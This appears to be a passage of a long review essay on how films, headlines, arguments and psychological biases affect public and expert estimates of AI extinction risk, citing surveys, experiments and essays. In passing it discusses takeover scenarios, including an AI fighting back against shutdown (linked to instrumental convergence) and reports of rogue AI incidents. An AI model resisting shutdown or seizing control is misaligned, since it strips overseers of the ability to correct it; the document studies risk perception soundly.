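*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. Asked which images they associate with AI on screen, 647 respondents chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. Of all respondents, 228 (19%) said that AI can take over the world. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to say this than people who did not.

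Among respondents who thought films and shows portray AI realistically, 24% believed that AI can take over the world, compared with 19% of those who found the portrayals unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but going by their counts for these two groups, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. Leaving aside those with no opinion, 83% of the people who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of the others. They could be both more optimistic and more likely to believe in a takeover if they take both hopeful and frightening portrayals seriously.

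Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Repeating the interviews gives a better idea of cause than a single survey would. In the first interview, they asked people what came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, most often the Terminator films, and 13% described AI as a danger. Only 56 people, or 3%, talked about AI taking over or the end of the world.

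People who watched more science fiction were more likely to mention science fiction, but no more likely to describe AI as a danger. On a scale from 0 to 4, each step up in how often someone watched it predicted a change in support for AI of 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Each step up in how often they followed technology news predicted a rise of 0.10 points. Brewer and colleagues found that news coverage in those months was mostly favourable, with 55% presenting AI as a source of progress and 33% as something out of control or catastrophic.

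Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Watching more of it was associated with growing support for AI among people who followed technology news closely, but with falling support among those who often talked about technology with friends and family. These combinations explained only a little of the variation in people's later attitudes, less than one percentage point.

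Asking people about their viewing habits is a cruder test of a film's influence than showing them the film. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors, some participants watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others watched a different film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. This clearer idea was associated with a stronger sense of connection between robots and themselves, which in turn was associated with a more welcoming attitude. A film can apparently make an unfamiliar technology less strange, although a film in which robots exterminate humanity might not have the same effect.

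### "Killer robots"

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, call them "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of scaremongering. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in an experiment they describe on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several popular films and shows they had seen, including some about killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" in the survey made people more hostile to them.

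Neither the label nor the reminder changed opinion in the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, but answering the film questions first strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. Because this effect appeared in one subgroup and not in the whole sample, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It is plausible, though, because a question about films can only bring back images that a person already has.

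In earlier research, Carpenter found that the label made no difference to support for a ban, whether it described the weapons or the campaign against them. She attributed this to people finding the weapons themselves frightening. Respondents' explanations fit this, since few mentioned science fiction and most gave moral or tactical objections.

AI researchers have probably seen more science fiction than the average American. If so, the null result for the public is weak evidence about them, and they may resemble the devoted viewers. But Young and Carpenter asked whether people oppose a kind of weapon, and someone can oppose it without expecting a catastrophe.

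Other experiments have varied how a text presents AI. In one that Brewer and colleagues summarise, people saw pictures of menacing film machines or friendly robots alongside a text that presented AI either as progress or as a danger slipping out of control. Support for AI was highest when the friendly pictures appeared with the hopeful text, and lowest when the menacing pictures appeared with the alarming one. In a thesis experiment by Obozintsev, by contrast, the way a text presented AI had almost no effect on people's perceptions or opinions. The only clear effect was that a text combining hope with popular concerns made people feel more positive. Yet participants kept mentioning threatening computers and killer robots when they described AI in their own words. Films may influence the images people use to talk about AI without changing how likely they think a disaster is.

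### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest experiments on warnings tested some critics' claim that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 Americans and Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

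In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

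The table compares people who read the catastrophe headlines with the control group. The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, which makes it likely that some results will be positive by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
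| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
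| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or about 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale the effect was proportionally smaller and could have been due to chance. The headlines didn't reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. The closest sign of a distraction effect was a fall in the judged impact of those harms in May, which did not recur in June. Whatever people had read, they rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones.

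The "capability" measure mixes judgments of possibility with judgments of probability. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, and a person can be sure that AI could one day cause a catastrophe and still think that it won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact, but the effects on likelihood that they report are for immediate harms. Their experiments therefore give good evidence that alarming headlines raise this combined rating, and much weaker evidence about judged probability alone.

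### Fear, hope and single victims

Johanna Roniger's master's study at Oxford, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, came fairly close to separating the effect of fear from the effect of facts. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups, one of which read no article. The other three read articles explaining that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article discussed only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from the dangers to the hopeful work.

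All the articles were about the same risk, but the frightening one raised ratings of it most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), the frightening article cut the share of people who chose 1 to a third of its level in the control group and raised the share who chose 7 from 2% to 9%. Estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe was within five or ten years followed the same pattern. Readers' reported fear explained most of the effect, but they also found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset it.

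The hopeful article also contained information that the frightening one left out. A person who learns that researchers are making progress on safety has a reason to lower their estimate, however they feel. There was only one article of each kind, so incidental features of the writing could have affected the results. Roniger says the study's limitations make it hard to draw firm recommendations from it.

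*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports another experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that gave the scale of the problem in numbers. Every story raised concern, but the versions about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

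Unlike statistics, one victim's story gives almost no information about how common a harm is, so the extra concern is hard to explain as a reasonable response to evidence about frequency. The most effective story was about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one the researchers had set in an imaginary future instead of taking from the news. But the researchers measured concern, which can rise for good reasons unrelated to frequency, such as a better understanding of what the victim goes through.

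A message can also make a risk seem greater without making people want to do anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They think people avoid thoughts of death, misjudge exponential growth and see little connection to their own lives. They and the Centre for Future Generations published a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk was the least effective theme and jobs and children were the most effective. This doesn't show that people think the risk of extinction is low, since someone can put it at 20% and still prefer to campaign about schools.

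### Before and after

In a 2023 study by the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, Alexia Georgiadis asked 500 American and Dutch people how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next century. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by an average of 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

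There was no control group, so the study cannot show how much the estimates would have risen if participants had watched an unrelated video and answered the same question again. Many would probably have repeated their first answer. But people who have just seen a warning about extinction can guess why they are being asked again, and that may have raised their estimates. The comparison between videos and articles is also weak, because the ten items, each given to 50 people, differed in speaker, length and argument as well as format. One of the most effective was a CNN clip featuring the physicist Stephen Hawking, and his fame may have mattered more than the video format.

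Georgiadis also asked participants to list the events most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. On average, 40% of them ranked AI higher after the article or video, or mentioned it for the first time. She counted these changes as increased awareness but treated falls the same as no change. Some people answer the same question slightly differently the second time, so this scoring counts random rises as increased awareness and ignores random falls. The average probability doesn't have this flaw, because rises and falls offset each other.

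The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* reports a second round in April 2023, with 350 Americans and seven media items. All seven raised the average estimate, by 4 to 11 points. The more trusted outlets generally produced more awareness of the risk. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News.

Trust can't explain everything, because the largest increase and one of the smallest both came from articles in *Time*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate by 11 points, and Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy's raised it by about 4. For several items, the medians rose less than the means, which suggests that a few people changed their estimates a lot while most changed them little. The large changes could reflect people who found an argument overwhelming or people who typed a number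 without much thought.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees took the same survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares analysed the 89 people whose answers they could match. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that this group's average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

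The increase varied with how much people said they had already heard about the arguments. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

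Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 went up and six went down. A split that uneven would be very rare if upward and downward changes were equally likely. Kestin and Soares give a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for each change having a 29 in 35 chance of being upward, compared with an even chance. So random answering did not cause the shift. But the ratio would be the same if something other than the arguments had pushed people upward, such as politeness towards a speaker.

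Kestin and Soares acknowledge this possibility. People who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree with him, although the survey was anonymous. One of the two researchers was also the speaker, so he had an interest in the result, but the survey used fixed questions and the report gives enough detail for readers to judge it. Self-selection is a larger problem. The audience chose to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, so they may have been unusually open to its argument, and sceptics could have reacted differently. The analysis includes only about half of those who attended. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the reported average increase is too large.

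The survey also made changes look larger or smaller than they were. Attendees chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range in their calculations. A move from 59% to 61% would therefore count as 20 points, and a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change. Attendees also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard many new points might reasonably have concluded that they had known only a little before, which would place people who learned a lot in the group with the largest increase.

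People's average confidence in their estimates also rose afterwards, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares think this fits with people having really updated their beliefs. It also fits Koehler's finding that people grow more confident in a possibility after spending time treating it as true.

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the point that language models learn from human writing and so may be good at interpreting human goals. Only two people changed their answers, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

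### An argument about music

A poll by AI Impacts, which runs the recurring survey of AI researchers, shows that a change in someone's answer may reveal little about the argument they have read. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll, which surveyed about 570 Americans over four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a second estimate. The initial estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

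In the first round, AI Impacts included counterarguments below each argument. Puzzlingly, many participants called the argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimate of the risk. In the polling with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 did not change it. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly on average. In the main round, which had none, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The real arguments raised estimates by an average of about 1.3 percentage points.

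The reversal rests on only 40 people, and AI Impacts compared different rounds instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments. Still, three people moved down for each one who moved up, which is unlikely to be chance. This doesn't necessarily mean the public is gullible, because someone who has heard that experts are worried may assume their reasons are unanswerable, and may sensibly become less worried on learning that each reason has a reply. One reader of the poll proposed adding a response to each counterargument, to see whether the effect would reverse again or disappear. If it kept reversing, the result would depend mainly on which side's argument came last.

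One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it only said that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments. AI Impacts concluded that it looked much like the rest, which weakens the hope that the public can tell real arguments from irrelevant ones.

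If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, only about 45 read each argument, so the exact ranking is unreliable. All eleven arguments had an average rating between 2 and 3, and few people probably thought hard about a short text in an online poll. The introduction may also have caused part of the increase, since telling people that a threat exists is a kind of warning. Without the music argument, a researcher would have attributed that effect to the content of the other ten. The before-and-after studies from Harvard and the Existential Risk Observatory had no such control, so part of their larger increases may have come from taking part in the study rather than from the case for AI risk.

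The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people with bad aims, catastrophic tools and the speed of change. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent were less effective, and the argument that experts are worried was the least effective. A reader suggested that this was because the argument mentioned a figure of 5%, lower than many participants' own estimates. Someone who had estimated 24% would have good reason to lower their estimate after learning that experts say 5%.

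How people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider, and others clicked a button for a range. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same point twice. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates before they had read anything, though the buttons gave no evidence about the risk. Nathan Young, who worked on the poll, thinks that buttons such as "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

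Some individual answers make no sense as reactions to an argument. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness, cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, and explained that most people expect AI to be good for future technology. Small average changes in a poll like this are hard to interpret because many such answers partly cancel out. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, but the poll's control argument and varied answer formats make it more informative than some larger studies.

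### Experts, and whether the effects last

There is little direct evidence on experts. The ten people at Harvard described themselves as experts, and the organisers did not check. The passages in Field's small experiment barely changed researchers' opinions, and experts' and superforecasters' estimates still differed widely after the 2022 tournament.

The best evidence that a warning can change researchers' minds comes from interviews with 97 of them in February and March 2022. The interviewer presented arguments that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended and will have a reason to avoid being switched off. Five or six months later, 51% said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, an analysis of the interviews, reports that 82 of the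 86 researchers contacted afterwards replied, so the answers don't come only from enthusiasts. It also found weak evidence that people new to AI safety were more likely to report a lasting change.

A long private interview about a researcher's own objections is very different from reading a headline. The researchers reported their own changes of mind, and there was no comparison group. Saying that the conversation affected their beliefs also doesn't show whether they now think a catastrophe is likelier. But some changes were quite specific. Of 30 researchers who said at some point that nobody would ever build AI as capable as humans, nine went on to estimate when it might arrive. This matters because estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast people expect AI to progress.

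Both the Harvard event and the interviews suggest that newcomers change their minds most. One explanation is that experts know enough to resist a vivid story. Another is that such stories have already influenced them. A researcher who read a gripping book about superintelligence as a student may have chosen a career because of it, and another version of the same story would then change nothing. An experiment on working researchers can't distinguish these explanations, because the stories may have influenced them before it began.

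Stories may also influence which dangers experts discuss, even if they don't change any estimates. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert in the arts and humanities said that books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark contain wonderful stories about how a superintelligent system might emerge and cause harm. The expert added that these stories make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. If this one expert is right, stories could also influence surveys by suggesting to their designers which catastrophe to ask about.

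Little is known about how long the effects last. The experiments with headlines, articles and arguments measured people's answers soon after they read them, and the Harvard survey ended with the event. The Existential Risk Observatory says that, in earlier research, about half of such effects tended to persist, but it did not question its own participants again. Only the interview study measured answers after a longer delay, of about half a year.

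Public awareness of extinction risk from AI has risen since 2022. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* tracks the share of Americans who name AI, without prompting, among the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. It was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Each survey was a rough measure, and some respondents did not take the question seriously. The organisation guesses that faster progress in AI and a summer of heavily reported incidents with rogue AI systems caused the latest rise. If so, events caused part of the increase, not just the stories about them. People kept seeing new reports, so we can't tell from the trend how long the effect of a single report lasts.

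## Which feelings and habits of thought lower estimates of AI risk?

Nobody has ever seen AI cause human extinction, and people tend to feel little alarm about dangers that nobody has seen happen. Climate change is the best-studied example.

### Dangers outside anyone's experience

Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, tries to explain why the public worried less about global warming than climate scientists did. She argues that people learn about a risk either by living with it or by reading about it, and that living with it has the stronger effect on their feelings. Parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine may refuse it. Their doctor knows the same figure but also remembers thousands of children who were fine.

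Weber reports two experiments in which people chose between a sure payment and a gamble with the same average payoff. In one, they learned what each option paid by drawing as many cards as they liked from two decks. In the other, they saw pie charts of the odds. The table gives the share who chose the sure payment.

| Sure payment | Gamble | After drawing cards | After seeing charts |
|---|---|---|---|
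| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 68% | 40% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 39% | 25% |
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 58% | 24% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 42% | 45% |

The choice between a sure $9 and a gamble is the most like a rare disaster, because the gamble usually pays slightly more but pays nothing one time in ten. Most people who saw the charts took the $9, while most people who drew cards gambled. Weber attributes this to people giving the most weight to recent draws, which seldom include a rare card. Some people may never have seen an empty card, since someone who draws ten cards from that deck has a 35% chance of missing every one. When people do draw an empty card, they give it more weight than it deserves, so learning from experience can also produce sudden alarm.

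This evidence is experimental, but it concerns choices about small sums, and nobody had to state a probability. Rare outcomes also can't explain the whole difference between the two experiments, because the two groups differed by 34 percentage points even on the choice between $1 and an even chance of $2, which involved no rare outcome.

A researcher who has used AI tools every day for years is in a similar position to the people with the cards. Thousands of uneventful days make the tools feel safe, and nobody alive can have experienced human extinction. But Weber doesn't think experts are always calmer than the public. Climate scientists were more worried than the public, partly because some had seen the Arctic changing and partly because they trusted their models. Technical experts were less worried than the public about nuclear power, which she links to familiarity. AI researchers could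 resemble either the climate scientists or the nuclear experts.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described this emotional distance in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He imagined flames and charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, but for AI risk he could come up only with "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. For years he found the arguments convincing without feeling worried, and he took the lack of worry as a reason to doubt them, though he now gives it less weight. The Second World War also seemed abstract in 1935, and Carlsmith quotes Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, as saying that "abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world".

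Carlsmith also thinks that people get used to AI quickly. A feat that sounded frightening in advance, such as winning a medal at the mathematical olympiad, can seem harmless when it happens because people's daily lives haven't changed.

Concern for victims grows much more slowly than their number, a pattern psychologists call psychic numbing. Eight billion deaths don't feel eight thousand times worse than a million. Numbing changes how bad an outcome seems, whereas estimates of extinction risk concern how likely it is. Numbing could still lower those estimates indirectly if researchers who feel no urgency never look into the arguments, but this is only a conjecture.

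Worrying about other things may also reduce worry about extinction. Weber describes a study in which Argentine farmers rated their worries before and after receiving a forecast of bad weather. Their concern about the climate rose and their concern about politics fell, although the political situation had not changed. An AI researcher preoccupied with biased algorithms might likewise worry less about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some reason to doubt this, because headlines about catastrophe did not reliably reduce concern about AI's immediate harms. However, the experiments did not test whether headlines about immediate harms reduce concern about catastrophe.

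### Resemblance to a film

When Carlsmith first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. People who make this comparison may mean that the idea comes from fiction and therefore isn't serious.

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that fiction is not evidence for a scenario. Storytellers choose what is entertaining, and a film in which humanity suddenly dies out without a fight would be no fun to watch. They must also commit to one course of events, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many or say "I don't know".

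Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds. He gives the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, starting odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. It would take 98 bits of evidence to raise the odds to 1 to 4, at which point the scenario would be worth discussing. Someone who starts by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped the step of finding that evidence. Yudkowsky says such a film "is not believed, but it is available", and people treat it like a historical case.

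Fictional evidence can lower an estimate as well as raise it. A person who takes *The Terminator* as the scenario can point out that time travel is impossible and that armies of robots would be easy to spot, and then feel that they have answered the concern about AI when they have only rebutted the film's plot. Yudkowsky remarks that making people start by refuting *Terminator* would be a good way to discredit the concern.

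Yudkowsky's other point is that resemblance to fiction is not evidence against a scenario. He and Nate Soares make it in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel with a nuclear bomb that, unlike real ones, burned for days instead of exploding all at once. When Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about an atomic bomb, Roosevelt could have dismissed it as something out of Wells. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that science fiction writers are neither prophets nor "anti-prophets" whose words are guaranteed to be wrong.

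If films depict real future dangers as often as imaginary ones, a scenario's resemblance to a film has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the estimate of its probability. Yudkowsky and Soares may be slightly too generous to the scenario, because filmmakers like drama and may well prefer dangers that will never happen. If films depicted 60% of imaginary dangers and only 30% of real ones, the likelihood ratio would be one half, and an estimate of 10% should fall to about 5%. Even a bias this strong would not justify dismissing the scenario.

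The forum contributor skluug thinks *The Terminator* resembles the serious argument for AI risk because both assume that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. In the second film, the machine fights back when people try to switch it off, which is close to what safety researchers mean by instrumental convergence.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee defends a narrower version of the film objection in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024). He calls it silly to dismiss a scenario as science fiction, but he thinks a film-like plot is a warning sign because films reduce gradual change involving many people to a few characters and a single turning point. A film about Alan Turing, for example, shows him breaking German codes with about six colleagues, though thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park.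 Lee sees the same simplification in stories where one AI system suddenly improves itself and takes over the world. Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 model credits 736 people, compared with about 170 for Llama 2, and Meta was already using AI to filter and write training data. He expects AI to take over such work gradually, with no single moment of takeoff.

Lee's objection is a good reason to lower the probability of a sudden takeover by a single system. It applies less to a slow handover of decisions to many systems, which has no hero or turning point. He argues against that scenario by saying that AI systems don't pursue long-term goals, since ChatGPT, for example, started afresh with every conversation. That argument is weaker now that AI agents often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

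No one knows how often experts lower their estimates because of a film. The evidence consists of arguments and anecdotes like Carlsmith's. An experimenter could test for this effect by giving researchers the same scenario with and without a reminder of *The Terminator* and comparing their estimates.

### Liking AI and earning a living from it

Motivated reasoning means demanding less evidence for conclusions people want to believe than for those they don't. AI researchers have reasons to want a low estimate of risk, since many enjoy the work and some own shares in the companies that employ them. The affect heuristic would lower estimates even without a motive, because people tend to judge things they like to be safe.

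The evidence on AI researchers is correlational. In a survey of 1,013 AI experts in late 2024, Pew Research Center found that 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Like the gap between industry and academic toxicologists, this could reflect loyalty, selection or knowledge. Gender may also contribute, since 63% of the men surveyed and 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If private companies employ relatively more men, their experts would seem more confident for that reason alone. The confidence question also wasn't about extinction.

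Field's survey is more directly relevant, and it gives the livelihood explanation little support. Industry respondents agreed only slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on the five-point scale), and there were fewer than 20 of them, so chance could easily produce that difference. They agreed less than academics that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29), that human-level AI is too far away to worry about (2.93 against 3.18), and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI (2.71 against 2.93). Employees defending their livelihood should have agreed with these statements more than academics did.

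People can also benefit from raising alarm about AI. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, argues that frightening stories attract larger audiences, and that companies and commentators use them to win attention. Safety researchers' salaries may depend on other people believing that AI is dangerous. A financial interest on either side is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

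### Death, embarrassment and Yoshua Bengio's account

People also avoid thinking about death. Carlsmith observes that everyone knows they will die, yet a diagnosis still comes as news. Their earlier calm was no evidence that they would live forever, and he suggests that a lack of dread about AI may be equally uninformative about the risk. The analogy is limited because people have overwhelming evidence that they will die and no such evidence about AI catastrophe.

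Fear of seeming alarmist probably affects what people say more than what they believe. skluug suspects that many advocates say AI risk is nothing like *The Terminator* mainly because they don't want to sound crazy. Scientists may also understate a danger out of professional caution. In 1939, by Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Fermi could have agreed with Szilard about precautions without changing his estimate. Anonymous surveys should reduce this kind of understatement, but they can't help if a researcher has avoided the subject for so long that they have no considered estimate.

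Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, gives the most detailed account of such avoidance in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He says he understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant emotionally for himself and his career. He kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He believed that human-level AI was decades or centuries off, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them.

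When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was impressed by its mastery of language, and GPT-4 then showed progress in reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. According to TIME's profile *Yoshua Bengio*, he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

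Bengio attributes the delay partly to researchers' self-image. They want to see themselves as doing good, he writes, and find it painful to think they may have contributed to something terrible, so they push the idea away or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

This is a personal account that he wrote after changing his mind. People who look back on an abandoned belief may exaggerate how much of it was wishful, because that makes the change easier to explain. He also gives a reason for the change that is unrelated to motives. A researcher who used to expect human-level AI in a century and now expects it in a decade should become more worried, even if they never avoided a painful thought. Researchers who thought the matter through in 2019 and are still calm have less reason to publish an essay about their feelings, so readers seldom hear from them.

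Bengio expects that biases still affect him. He writes that he can't ignore the empathy he feels for his grandchild, then 20 months old. That feeling could make a high estimate seem right to him, just as pride in his work may once have favored a low one.

### Fear that people can see coming

Carlsmith noticed that each time a better AI model comes out, many people who had not been worried become worried. He thinks some of them could have predicted this reaction and so should have been more worried already.

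His argument starts from the premise that AI will predictably get much better. People who followed the field before GPT-4 had good reason to expect something like it.

He then adds the premise that a danger often seems more real to people when they meet it than when they think about it in the abstract. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the new ones.

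The next premise comes from probability theory. A consistent person's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they may hold later, each weighted by its chance. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and sees a 60% chance that next year's models will be very capable. If they are, she expects to say 8%, and if they aren't, 0.5%. Her figures are consistent, because

0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 5%.

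Now suppose she admits that she would say 20% if she saw such models. That case alone adds 0.6 × 20% = 12% to her average future estimate, so the average would be more than twice her present estimate even if she said zero in the other case.

An expert who expects to become alarmed about AI risk can justify keeping her present estimate only by saying that the later alarm would be a mistake. She should raise her estimate now if her later reaction will be at least as trustworthy as her present one, which is the last premise the argument needs.

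The rule about averages still lets people predict which way their estimate will probably move. Carlsmith gives the example of a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign further down the river. Most likely they will see no sign, and their risk will rise to 10%. The 20% chance of seeing the sign and dropping to zero balances this small rise. Someone who thinks that advanced AI is likely and probably safe can similarly expect to become a little more worried as it approaches, but can't expect to jump to 50%.

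The same rule limits large increases. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold, because a probability can't fall below zero to make up for the rise. Carlsmith applies this to his own 5% estimate from 2021. He had put the chance of the relevant kind of AI at 65%, so his estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if anyone built it. He realised that he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk implied if he were looking at such a system, and he soon raised the estimate. The limit also applies to pessimists, so a person who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

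Carlsmith concedes that people with a phobia of flying, who know they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, shouldn't raise their estimates now. He says it is a judgment call whether AI is more like the plane or the war. He tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, and says he would also defer to a future self who turned out to be calmer. He also warns against applying the rule mechanically to tiny probabilities. Someone pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and a second later one in 10⁴⁰. The second answer is ten billion times the first, but only because the person had no exact figure in mind. Some people also report that their worry varies from day to day, perhaps because they can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once.

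The arithmetic is sound, but the argument depends mostly on the premise about trusting one's future reaction. Carlsmith supports that premise mainly with his own experience. His argument gives researchers a useful question to ask themselves, but it can't show that a particular low estimate is too low, because a researcher may honestly expect to stay calm.

### When calm may be justified

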